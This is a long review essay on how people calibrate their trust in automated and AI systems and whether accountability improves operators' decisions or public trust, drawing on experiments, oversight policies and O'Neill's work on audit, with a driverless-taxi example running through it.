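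*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant difference. The gain probably came from participants following correct advice more often rather than spotting more errors. If users perform better on average after a firm adds explanations, their trust may still be no better calibrated.

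### Over-trust and under-trust in experiments

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs, with help from an automated detector. Participants initially expected the detector to be reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable one, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation restored trust even when that trust was unwarranted.

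Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) found a more dramatic case of over-trust. A robot guided 26 people to a room, but guided half of them badly. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it fail minutes earlier. But some of their trust may have been in the university, since they could reasonably have assumed it would not let a robot lead them into a fire.

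Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people can also trust a model too little. In five experiments, participants chose whether to stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. The human forecasts had at least 15% more error than the model's. But participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

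Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) reported *algorithm appreciation* instead. In one experiment, people estimated a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw a suggested figure and could revise their estimate. The suggestion was the same in each case, but people moved 45% of the way towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. National security professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

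These results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes and Logg's had not. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* People can't perceive a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. They misjudge it if the available cues are poor or if they overlook or misread good ones. A smooth ride, for example, is easy to notice but is weak evidence of how a taxi responds to pedestrians. One person's judgement can also be a cue for another, as when a passenger relies on a certificate. This is one way accountability might improve calibration, provided the certifier's judgement was sound.

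Workload also affects how well people catch automation failures. In studies that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all of its failures, while people with several tasks missed many failures of highly reliable automation. Experienced pilots did no better. But after participants did the automated monitoring task themselves for ten minutes, they became substantially better at catching the automation's later failures. These findings may be more useful than the research on explanations to a taxi firm that wants attentive remote operators.

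Recent experiments have studied how trust changes with use. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 Americans a simulated AI assistant for three tasks. It was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For each of the ten questions in a task, participants chose to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next question right.

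Participants' estimates moved in the right direction but too slowly. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one correct or one incorrect answer, and used their replies to calculate how far a consistent reasoner's estimate should move. Participants' estimates moved about half that far. These estimates strongly predicted whether participants let the assistant answer, though people who were confident in their own ability were less inclined to do so.

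Beliefs also carried over between tasks. A participant who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next with an estimate three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all of them, and skill at one task is usually some evidence of skill at another. Operators at the pasteurisation plant kept their trust in separate controllers apart, but people have less reason to do this when a single assistant does everything. Someone who has learned to trust an AI agent with emails may still hand over her accounts too readily.

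One possible remedy for over-trust is to tell people about a system's limits. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, with 418 people in the UK. Each participant judged 15 predictions by an AI system about whether a mark on the skin was cancerous. Beforehand, some participants saw no example predictions, while others saw confident ones, unconfident ones, or both. Another group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly blurring or rotating a photograph could greatly change the prediction. The researchers compared each person's trust with how well the system performed on the cases that person saw.

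The kind of example made little difference. The warning about blurring and rotation helped more, but only compared with the group that saw no examples, only on ratings of individual predictions, and only on some of the benchmarks for the system's performance. This effect is described as reliable in the abstract but inconsistent in the discussion, and the second description fits the results better. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were correct, unlike those in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, who saw the answer every time.

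Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions they had read beforehand. On average, the set of cases accounted for 30.6% of the variance in how well calibrated people's ratings of individual predictions were, and the introductions for only 3.2%. But part of this difference comes from how calibration is calculated. If everybody had rated their trust at 70 out of 100 for every case, they would have looked well calibrated on a set where the system scored 70% and badly calibrated on a set where it scored 50%. The set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variance in the trust ratings themselves.

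### Problems of measurement

Questionnaires are the easiest way to measure trust, but they predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reports of how far they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People may also not distinguish between the concepts researchers ask about. In the skin cancer experiment, ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy correlated at between 0.87 and 0.93, so participants probably treated the three as much the same question.

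A questionnaire score also cannot show whether trust is too high without evidence of how well the system works. Complete trust in a pocket calculator, for example, is close to correct. Beltrão and colleagues showed short videos about facial recognition to 711 people in a study of policing and 227 in a study of payments, and asked how much they trusted the technology. They propose that the best scores are moderate to high, and that "I trust it completely" may be a sign of over-trust. That answer is a sensible reason to ask further questions, but it does not establish over-trust by itself. Lee and See also describe an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those with a weak tendency detected 18.7%, so people who are inclined to trust may be better at noticing when they should not.

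Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, since people rely on systems for other reasons too. Results also depend on when trust is measured. If trust recovers gradually after a fault, a survey taken the next day will show less trust than one taken a month later, even if the system has worked perfectly in between. First impressions can last even longer; according to Lee and See, people who first encounter automation while it is unreliable trust it less even after it has improved. Researchers who measure trust only once cannot distinguish a lasting judgement from a temporary reaction, which will matter when comparing trust before and after a regulator acts.

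Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to measure calibration continuously. They built a chatbot that produces one score for the user's trust and another for its own trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1, and responds when the gap becomes too large. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in sessions with 144 recorded steps. The trust score depended mostly on whether participants accepted the chatbot's answers. The trustworthiness score started at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general benchmark, and then changed as observers labelled events in the session as good or bad.

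All 15 sessions opened in "under-trust" because the participants' starting scores, which ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, were all below 0.925. Yet the same people had reported a fairly positive attitude, averaging 5.0 out of 7. A benchmark result is a poor guide to how well a chatbot will weigh the evidence in an employment dispute. No one has shown, either, that 0.7 on a scale based on users' choices and ratings means the same as 0.7 on a scale based on observers' labels.

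The order of events could also create apparent over-trust. When observers planted a flaw in an answer, the machine score fell before the participant had read the answer. In one legal session, the machine score dropped to 0.492 while the participant's score stayed at 0.876. The participant's score fell to 0.650 only at the next step. Delay did not fully explain the gaps, because after 16 of 25 such events the participant's score did not move even at the next step. Ding and colleagues present the study as a test of their tool, not of its users. The study's main lesson is that a gap between two scores is evidence of miscalibration only if both measure the same thing.

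Outside the laboratory, a system's reliability may be unknown. Under a model rule that judges in New York's courts can now adopt, anyone who files a document written with AI must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and review its output carefully. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence* that this amounts to requiring filers to calibrate their trust without the evidence they need to do so. Existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but not how serious the errors are or how likely a reviewer is to catch them.

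Some errors are also very hard to catch by review. A lawyer can discover that the tool invented a case by looking it up, but would have to redo the research to discover that the tool left out an important precedent. Courts can hold lawyers accountable for how they rely on AI, but lawyers need more than that to know when to rely on it.

### Whether trust is the wrong target

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, think researchers have stretched the idea of calibration too far. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but that is very weak evidence that she made a good decision. She might have done better to wait, turn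 back or ask someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol's argument depends on a distinction from decision theory. In a *small-world* problem, people know the options and possible outcomes, and can in principle learn the probabilities. In a *large-world* problem, they lack this knowledge and may still be working out what they want. Calibration requires a right answer to compare the system with and a benchmark that does not change. Benk and Sokol argue that large-world problems often provide neither, especially since an AI system's advice may change the user's goals. They want researchers to study how people and AI systems frame a decision together, as well as whether people accept the result.

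This objection is partly right, because the reliance threshold formula is useless to somebody who cannot say what would count as success or how bad failure would be. A person who asks a chatbot whether to change careers is in roughly this position. But the hiker is a weaker example than it seems. She had good reason to trust the tool about distance and no reason to trust it about shelter, and functional specificity is meant to capture that distinction. Benk and Sokol could reply that measuring her trust would not have prompted her to ask about shelter. That is true, but calibration can still be worth aiming for even if it is not enough for a good decision.

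Many large decisions also contain smaller questions that have correct answers. Deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, which may have no correct answer, can involve checking whether a cited case exists. Benk and Sokol admit that judging decisions by how people made them is difficult, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful after her injury. They claim only that calibration is not a general-purpose standard, not that trust is irrelevant.

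Getting round roadworks safely is close to a small-world problem for a driverless taxi, and good records of the car's performance could help the operator and the passenger calibrate their trust. Whether the city should have driverless taxis at all is a large-world problem, because residents disagree about what would count as success. Someone who opposes them because they will put drivers out of work does not necessarily trust the cars too little, and better crash statistics would give her no reason to change her mind.

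## What happens when the human user must answer for the outcome

Good records of a driverless taxi's performance help the remote operator only if she uses them and checks the paths the car suggests. Employers usually try to ensure this by making operators answer for what they approve, as courts do with lawyers who file documents written with AI. This could make the operator more attentive and better at telling safe paths from unsafe ones. It could also leave her judgement unchanged and only make her more or less willing to approve any path, depending on which mistakes get her into trouble. Experiments have found both effects.

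### Accountable students and pilots

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking. It leads to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both in 80 students using a simple flight simulator. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watch gauges and press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

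The aid failed to flag six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students relied on the aid when they shouldn't have even though they underrated it, guessing that it flagged about 81% of events when it flagged 94%. Taking it away would not have solved the problem, because students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, against 84 for those without it.

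In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used much the same task to test whether accountability reduces these errors. Each student had to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed or how well they tracked the target, except for one group that did not have to justify anything. Students who answered for accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. Answering for speed or tracking did not help.

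This is probably because checking a gauge takes time and attention away from the joystick. Someone who must defend her accuracy has to check, but someone who must defend her speed or tracking has a reason not to. The researchers attributed errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission partly to not looking at the other instruments and partly to a belief that the aid's judgement was better. A taxi firm that scores its operators on response speed should therefore expect faster approvals, but not more careful ones.

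Shah and Bliss reported a similar benefit in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017). They gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but the difference disappeared among accountable students. This does not establish that accountability improved their calibration. They may have noticed when the aid was wrong, but they would also have done equally well with either version if they had ignored it altogether.

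Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only these two studies of accountable users of automation and added a third. In it, 40 people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. People who think nobody is recording anything may stop trying, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of accountability in workplaces where managers already keep records.

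Professionals may also respond differently from students. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

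One explanation is that professional pilots already answer to their airline and to aviation authorities, so an experimenter can add little accountability. Another is that conscientious people both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling may not cause the checking. The researchers found this pattern only in an analysis after the fact, so they could not rule this out. An airline might get more checking by selecting or training pilots who feel accountable than by adding another review, but the study cannot show that this would work.

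The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An operator explaining a decision to a forum may therefore sincerely describe evidence that never existed, so the forum needs recordings of what was on the screen.

### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on many kinds of judgement and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. They concluded that people are most likely to think self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, want accuracy, care how people reached their judgement, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

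These conditions make it harder for people to protect themselves without thinking. If the operator knows that her manager wants the taxis to keep moving, approving the path is the easiest choice to defend. If she learns only after a near miss that she must explain herself, she will look for reasons why she was right. If she doesn't know what the reviewer thinks, she has to anticipate several objections, and may notice a good one. Even then, accountability mostly corrects mistakes that come from too little effort, and it cannot help her see a pedestrian outside the camera's view.

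Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Wilkins points out that people usually know who will judge them, such as managers or voters. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) shows the danger of this in an experiment with staff at several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability could push people towards information their own audience would accept rather than the most accurate information. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

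Tetlock also said that people need to respect the audience they answer to. This gives some support to the view that accountability depends on trust, though the trust is the operator's in her reviewer, not the public's in the taxis. An operator who thinks the firm is looking for somebody to sack has little reason to examine her own mistakes in front of it. Small changes in wording may matter too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) contrasts asking people to help the reviewer understand their view with ordering them to defend it.

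Patil and colleagues also compare *process accountability* with *outcome accountability*. Under the first, the operator answers for how she reached her decision, for example whether she looked at all the camera views, and under the second, for whether the car got through safely. Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. It makes people search for information more thoroughly, give better-calibrated probabilities and become less likely to stick with a failing course of action just because they have already invested in it.

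Patil and colleagues have two doubts about this evidence. First, participants in the laboratory usually did not know which procedures their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think, whereas an employee with an official checklist can tick every box without thinking. Second, participants who answered for their process often expected an interviewer to take an interest in their reasoning, while some of those who answered for outcomes just received a bonus if they did well. Feeling respected may explain part of the difference.

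Holding people accountable for outcomes can lead them to manipulate the results they are judged on. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), recount that division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers reported steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the firm. But in a later ten-month tournament on forecasting world events, people held accountable for their accuracy beat those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew over time.

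The forecasters had many questions with clear answers, so luck tended to average out. A remote operator may approve thousands of paths without a collision, and one collision is weak evidence of how carefully she usually checks. Process accountability therefore seems better for her, provided reviewers examine samples of her decisions and don't just count completed checklists. The firm can more reasonably answer for outcomes because it sees the results of every operator's decisions.

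### How blame changes the threshold

Accountability can also change people's decisions without improving their judgement. Tetlock and Mellers imagine analysts who are equally good at spotting countries that are secretly developing nuclear weapons. One dreads missing a case, so she raises the alarm on weak evidence. Another waits for strong evidence because she dreads a false alarm. Threatening to blame the second analyst for missed cases will make her miss fewer, but she will raise more false alarms.

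The reliance threshold, L / (L + B), shows how the same thing can happen with an automated system. As before, let the gain B be 1 and the loss L be 9, this time for everyone affected, including the operator, so the threshold is 0.90.

Suppose the operator expects her employer to blame her personally for any failure, and this adds 10 to her perceived loss. Her L is then 19, and her threshold rises to 19/20, or 0.95. If instead she can blame the machine and escape some of the usual consequences, her L might fall to 4 and her threshold to 4/5, or 0.80.

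| What the operator expects | L as she sees it | Her threshold | System's reliability | What she does | Average effect at the original stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blame | 19 | 0.95 | 93% | Rejects it | Forgoes a gain of 0.30 |
| Blame passes to the machine | 4 | 0.80 | 85% | Accepts it | Causes a loss of 0.50 |

The gain in the first row is 0.93 × 1 − 0.07 × 9, and the loss in the second is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 × 1. In both cases, the operator's trust may be perfectly calibrated, meaning that she knows exactly how reliable the system is. Her reliance is still wrong for everyone else because her stakes differ from theirs, so training her to trust the system more accurately would not help.

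Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, cites evidence of both distortions. The survey's main source on excessive caution is Allen and Choudhury (2022), who had corporate IT support workers solve problems with and without an algorithmic tool. Only workers with moderate experience did significantly better with the tool. The most experienced workers were the best at complementing it, for example by spotting its mistakes, but they also tended to reject its advice. According to Irlenbusch, they did so because they felt more accountable for the possible consequences of accepting bad advice.

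This explanation is plausible but uncertain, since Allen and Choudhury inferred it from interviews and further analysis and did not randomly assign workers to be more or less accountable. People may also reject advice because they like being in charge. Irlenbusch describes experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused superior agents even when those agents were human.

Higher stakes do not always make people more cautious. Greiner and colleagues (2026) found that people relied more on algorithmic advice when their pay depended on their performance than when it was fixed. The formula is consistent with this, because a performance bonus raises both the gain from being right and the loss from being wrong, whereas blame without matching credit raises only the loss.

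The most direct evidence for the opposite distortion comes from Feier and colleagues (2022). In their experiment, some people delegated a task, and others could punish them if it went badly. Delegating to a machine that failed reduced the punishment, and delegating to a human did not bring a comparable reduction. Someone who knows this has a selfish reason to prefer a machine even if it performs no better than a human, or slightly worse.

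People seem willing to delegate moral decisions to AI. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants moral decisions that affected real donations, and they delegated these to AI more often than to another human. Köbis and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12% to 16% were when they could delegate the reporting to a machine by setting a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Irlenbusch attributes the dishonesty to the ambiguity of such instructions, since someone who asks for profit has not explicitly asked for a lie. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that users feel less responsible for racially biased decisions when an AI system has contributed to them.

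The die-roll experiment supports the example only indirectly, because cheating through a machine is different from accepting a machine that often fails. It does add a reason not to treat use of AI as evidence of trust, since some people may use AI expecting it to be blamed instead of them.

An employer can also blame people for rejecting the system. If the operator suffers a penalty P whenever she overrides a path that would have been safe, her threshold becomes L / (L + B + P). With L at 9, B at 1 and P at 5, it falls from 0.90 to 0.60. Firms that track how often staff override software and treat overrides as a sign of poor performance may be creating this penalty unintentionally. Staff would then approve nearly everything, and an outsider could easily mistake this for trust.

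### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots put the plane into a stall from which it never recovered. The pilots did make errors, and much of the coverage concentrated on them, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they then had to take control in an emergency. Another case is the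 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light showed operators that a valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had closed.

The remote operator in the taxi city is in a similar position. She approved the path, but the firm chose how many cars she watched and what she could see on her screen. If the firm disciplines her and changes nothing else, the next operator will probably make the same mistake.

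But operators are sometimes negligent. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television programme on a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber faced no criminal charges. Investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak oversight of its drivers. If nobody blamed operators, they would lose the incentive that made Skitka's students more careful. Elish's argument is better as a warning against blaming only the operator than as a reason to excuse operators.

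Experiments give some support to the worry that people blame humans too readily. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made errors, people blamed the machine less.

This looks inconsistent with the finding by Feier and colleagues that a machine protects people from punishment, but the humans in the two experiments were in different positions. In Feier's, they handed over a task and stepped back, as a manager does when she buys a system, while in Awad's they shared control and could have prevented the harm. Blame may therefore move from the person who chose the machine to the person who supervises it. In a taxi firm, that would make managers too ready to adopt a poor system and operators too reluctant to accept a good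 system's suggestions. This is a conjecture, because no experiment has yet tested both positions together.

### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments respond to the risks of automated decisions by requiring a human to review them. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies for government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the required review, since they miss the system's errors and override its good advice. Second, by relying on that review, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. The law thus turns an official who has a few minutes to review each benefit decision into a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failures of a system they barely control.

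CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise warns in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes users' ability to control AI systems. Oversight can also fail when people defer too little. In a trial in Ghana, which Irlenbusch summarises, Awuah and colleagues (2026) found that fully automated screening of teachers worked better than AI-assisted human screening, because the evaluators ignored the AI's recommendations and went back to their own idiosyncratic grading.

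Green wants to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that any human review it proposes will work. The public could then examine and reject the plan. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* similarly places responsibility on the executives and technologists who run the system and design the review. It also describes a loophole in the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The law restricts solely automated decisions, so an organisation can try to escape the restriction by adding a human reviewer.

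One reply is that human review fails in some conditions and works in others. In another study that Irlenbusch describes, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people improved loan evaluations when they successfully corrected bad algorithmic recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to question the advice. In Skitka's simulator, people made fewer errors when they were held accountable for accuracy. These results are consistent with Green's proposal, which would allow human review where an agency can show that it helps, but they count against treating all human oversight as a formality.

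Defenders of oversight rules can also point to newer laws, such as the EU's AI Act, that put more of the burden on organisations. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits and remain aware of automation bias. Organisations that use these systems must choose overseers with suitable training and authority. This answers part of Green's complaint, because a firm could be at fault for giving a reviewer an impossible job. But the students in Skitka's simulator knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions, so awareness may achieve little unless overseers also have time to check and a reason to do so.

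A third reply is that human review has purposes other than catching errors. Tech Policy Press observes that people want something human in cold computerised systems, and Bauer and Gill (2024) found that people saw a human decision-maker's overriding an algorithmic score as an act of kindness. Somebody who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to a person, even if that person seldom changes the result. This is a good reason to give her a hearing, but it doesn't show that the hearing makes the algorithm safe.

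Institutional oversight could fail in similar ways. A committee that approves algorithms every month may become as inattentive as an official who approves decisions every minute, and it may also want to please the agency that appointed it. Its main advantage is that it can look at thousands of results together. A reviewer who sees one case at a time can hardly notice that a system is wrong more often about one group of people than another.

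### Varying trust and accountability separately

Experiments so far have mostly manipulated the user's accountability but not her trust in the system. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a trial that manipulates both. Participants predict demand for products from two numerical features. Some receive information about an AI forecasting tool's development, data and reliability, intended to raise or lower their trust in it. Separately, participants learn either that they are responsible for the tool's errors or that an outside analytics team is. The plan is to recruit about 400 people and divide them among five groups, one of which gets no AI advice.

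The main measure is *weight on advice*, the share of the distance from a person's first forecast to the tool's forecast that she moves after seeing it:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (AI forecast − first forecast)

Someone who first predicts sales of 100, sees the tool predict 140 and settles on 120 gives the tool's advice a weight of 20/40, or 0.5. Dharanikota and Ilango will also measure how far the final forecasts are from true demand, which matters because a higher weight is an improvement only if the advice is good.

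If blame mainly changes the threshold, participants should follow the tool more when the analytics team is responsible for its errors. If accountability mainly makes people more attentive, those who are responsible themselves should make more accurate forecasts, whether they rely on the advice more or less. The trial could also show whether accountability has a different effect on people who already trust the tool, but it is rather small for this. With about 80 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting such an interaction only if the effect differed between high-trust and low-trust participants by roughly 0.6 standard deviations.

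The trial also may not separate trust from a change in expected accuracy, because its trust manipulation tells people that the tool is more reliable, which gives them a good reason to rely on it whatever their attitude. The registration describes its analysis plan as set out before data collection, but it is dated March 30, 2026, and lists the intervention as starting on January 10, which leaves some doubt about the timing.

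A second experiment, also with about 400 people, will split accountability into who bears the blame, whether anyone monitors the tool's performance, and whether users can challenge its output. Dharanikota and Ilango list the trial as running until December 2027 and have posted no results.

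## The argument that accountability builds public trust

A taxi firm can hold its remote operator to account in ways that improve her decisions, but the pedestrian on the pavement will not be in the room when it does. For accountability to build the pedestrian's trust, somebody's behaviour has to improve, and news of this has to get out. The usual argument therefore needs four premises:

1. Accountability makes firms and operators behave better.
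2. It produces evidence of how they behave.
3. The public can see this evidence and use it.
4. The public then trusts firms and operators as far as the evidence warrants.

If all four premises are true, people will trust well-run firms more and badly run firms less, so trust will rise overall only if enough firms deserve it. Some premises can also fail while others hold. For example, a regulator that inspected the taxi firm in secret might make its cars much safer without changing anybody's opinion of them.

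### Incentives and evidence

In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill defends versions of the first two premises. Accountability gives people a reason to behave well, because somebody may catch and punish them if they don't. For example, managers know there will be trouble if an auditor won't give their accounts a clean report. Accountability can also give outsiders evidence. Parents who cannot judge a school's teaching can read what the inspectors thought of it, and a school with a bad report may struggle to fill its places.

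O'Neill does not think audits should aim simply to increase trust. Trust is for other people to give or withhold, and she sees no value in an audit that encourages people to trust the untrustworthy. She also doubts that many existing accountability systems provide good incentives or good evidence.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), from her BBC Reith Lectures, Onora O'Neill describes how targets distorted public services in Britain. A hospital could shorten its waiting list by concentrating on certain procedures, even if other patients needed treatment more. A school could improve its results by choosing an exam board that set easier papers. If a regulator judged taxi firms by crashes per mile, a firm could improve its record by sending its cars round quiet suburbs at night. Record-keeping also takes time that doctors would otherwise spend with patients, and monitoring may separately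 affect people's motivation to do good work.

The evidence can be too complex or too simple to help the public. Hospitals ask patients to sign consent forms that many cannot understand. The signature protects the hospital from liability, but O'Neill thinks patients might trust doctors much more if they got a simpler, honest account of the treatment. School league tables are easy to read, but a table based on average exam passes counts a pass in any subject as worth the same. The prospect of publication can also make the evidence worse, as when employers write bland references because they expect them to become public.

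The taxi firm would have the same difficulty after its near miss. It could publish every sensor log, but the pedestrian could not understand them. It could instead publish a safety score out of ten, but that might leave out incidents in which its cars frightened people without touching them.

### Whether accountability has failed to raise trust

O'Neill's broadest objection is that by 2009 institutions had spent twenty or thirty years strengthening accountability to improve trust, while polls in Britain and elsewhere generally showed trust falling. People would suspect that any other remedy with this record was the wrong one.

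This inference is weak as it stands. Governments may have strengthened accountability because trust already seemed to be falling, as Bovens suggests, and trust might have fallen further without it. O'Neill also accepts that malpractice, corruption and incompetence caused some of the loss. To find out what accountability contributed, researchers would need to compare similar professions or countries that strengthened it at different times. The history does count against the promise that more accountability would visibly restore trust. O'Neill used it in roughly this way in 2002, judging the "revolution in accountability" by its own standards.

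It is also unclear how far trust fell, and O'Neill herself gives good reasons for doubt. In a 2007 poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. But each answer averages a person's judgements about many people and tasks. People also act as though they trust institutions they claim to distrust. They call the police when they feel threatened, and they drink tap water without boiling it first, as they could if they seriously feared it.

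This argument about behaviour proves less than O'Neill wants because it treats reliance as trust. She concedes that actions reveal little about trust when people have no choice, and the pedestrian has none. Her two arguments also weaken each other, because if polls do not measure trust, falling poll numbers do not show that accountability has failed to produce it.

Even a real fall in trust could be a success for accountability. Suppose a city has ten taxi firms and residents trust all of them. A new inspectorate finds that three are unsafe, and residents stop trusting those three. The share of firms that residents trust has fallen from 100% to 70%, but they now trust exactly the firms that deserve it. A poll about taxi firms in general would record only the decline.

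Residents might instead conclude that all ten firms are probably unsafe. O'Neill gives a reason to expect this: commentators treat the worst cases in a profession as typical, while good work goes unreported. A poll would have to ask about each firm separately to tell these outcomes apart. If accountability works, the gap in trust between good and bad firms should widen, whatever happens to the average. The polls O'Neill describes mostly asked about whole professions, so they cannot show whether this happens.

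O'Neill's own remedy is "intelligent accountability". Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work, within a framework of financial and other reporting. They would explain their successes and failures to independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence. These people would report a judgement instead of standard indicators, and non-experts would also have to be able to understand the result. She warns against separating the two audiences, with audit for the professionals and "PR for the punters".

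After the near miss, for example, a team of independent engineers could watch the recordings, question the operator and her manager, and publish a short, plain report on whether the firm gives each operator too many cars to watch. The pedestrian would probably learn more from this than from the logs or the score. But the public would then depend heavily on the engineers, because it takes another expert to check an expert's judgement. Detailed rules are a clumsy way to control people, however it is often easy to check whether somebody has followed them.

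### Trust in AI as an institution

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, expect less of the public than O'Neill does. They point out that people often don't know when they have encountered an AI system, and that there are too many systems for anyone to assess each one. The public can therefore relate to AI only as an institution, by which they mean all the rules for AI and the resources for enforcing them. On this view, the public distrusts AI because nobody seems to be controlling it, rather than because people don't understand how it works.

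The theory draws on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who analysed institutions in terms of three structures. *Signification* is the shared meaning of symbols, such as a doctor's white coat. *Legitimation* is an institution's norms and values, which become visible when it punishes members who break them. *Domination* is power over things and people, such as a regulator's power to take cars off the road. People trust an institution when these structures fit together and visibly work.

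Outsiders judge an institution mostly by its representatives' conduct, which sociologists call *facework*. A regulator does good facework by announcing that it has stopped the use of a harmful system, and a firm by displaying a certificate and explaining how rigorous the certifier was. Firms do bad facework when they hide failures or certify themselves.

Knowles and Richards think explaining to the public how an AI system works is also bad facework. It may imply that people have to decide for themselves which systems to trust, when they ought to be able to live "both unconcerned and unharmed" by AI. They say firms should instead write documentation for expert auditors, who would have the power to act on it and would gradually build up something like case law. People could still sue, and their lawsuits would add to the precedents.

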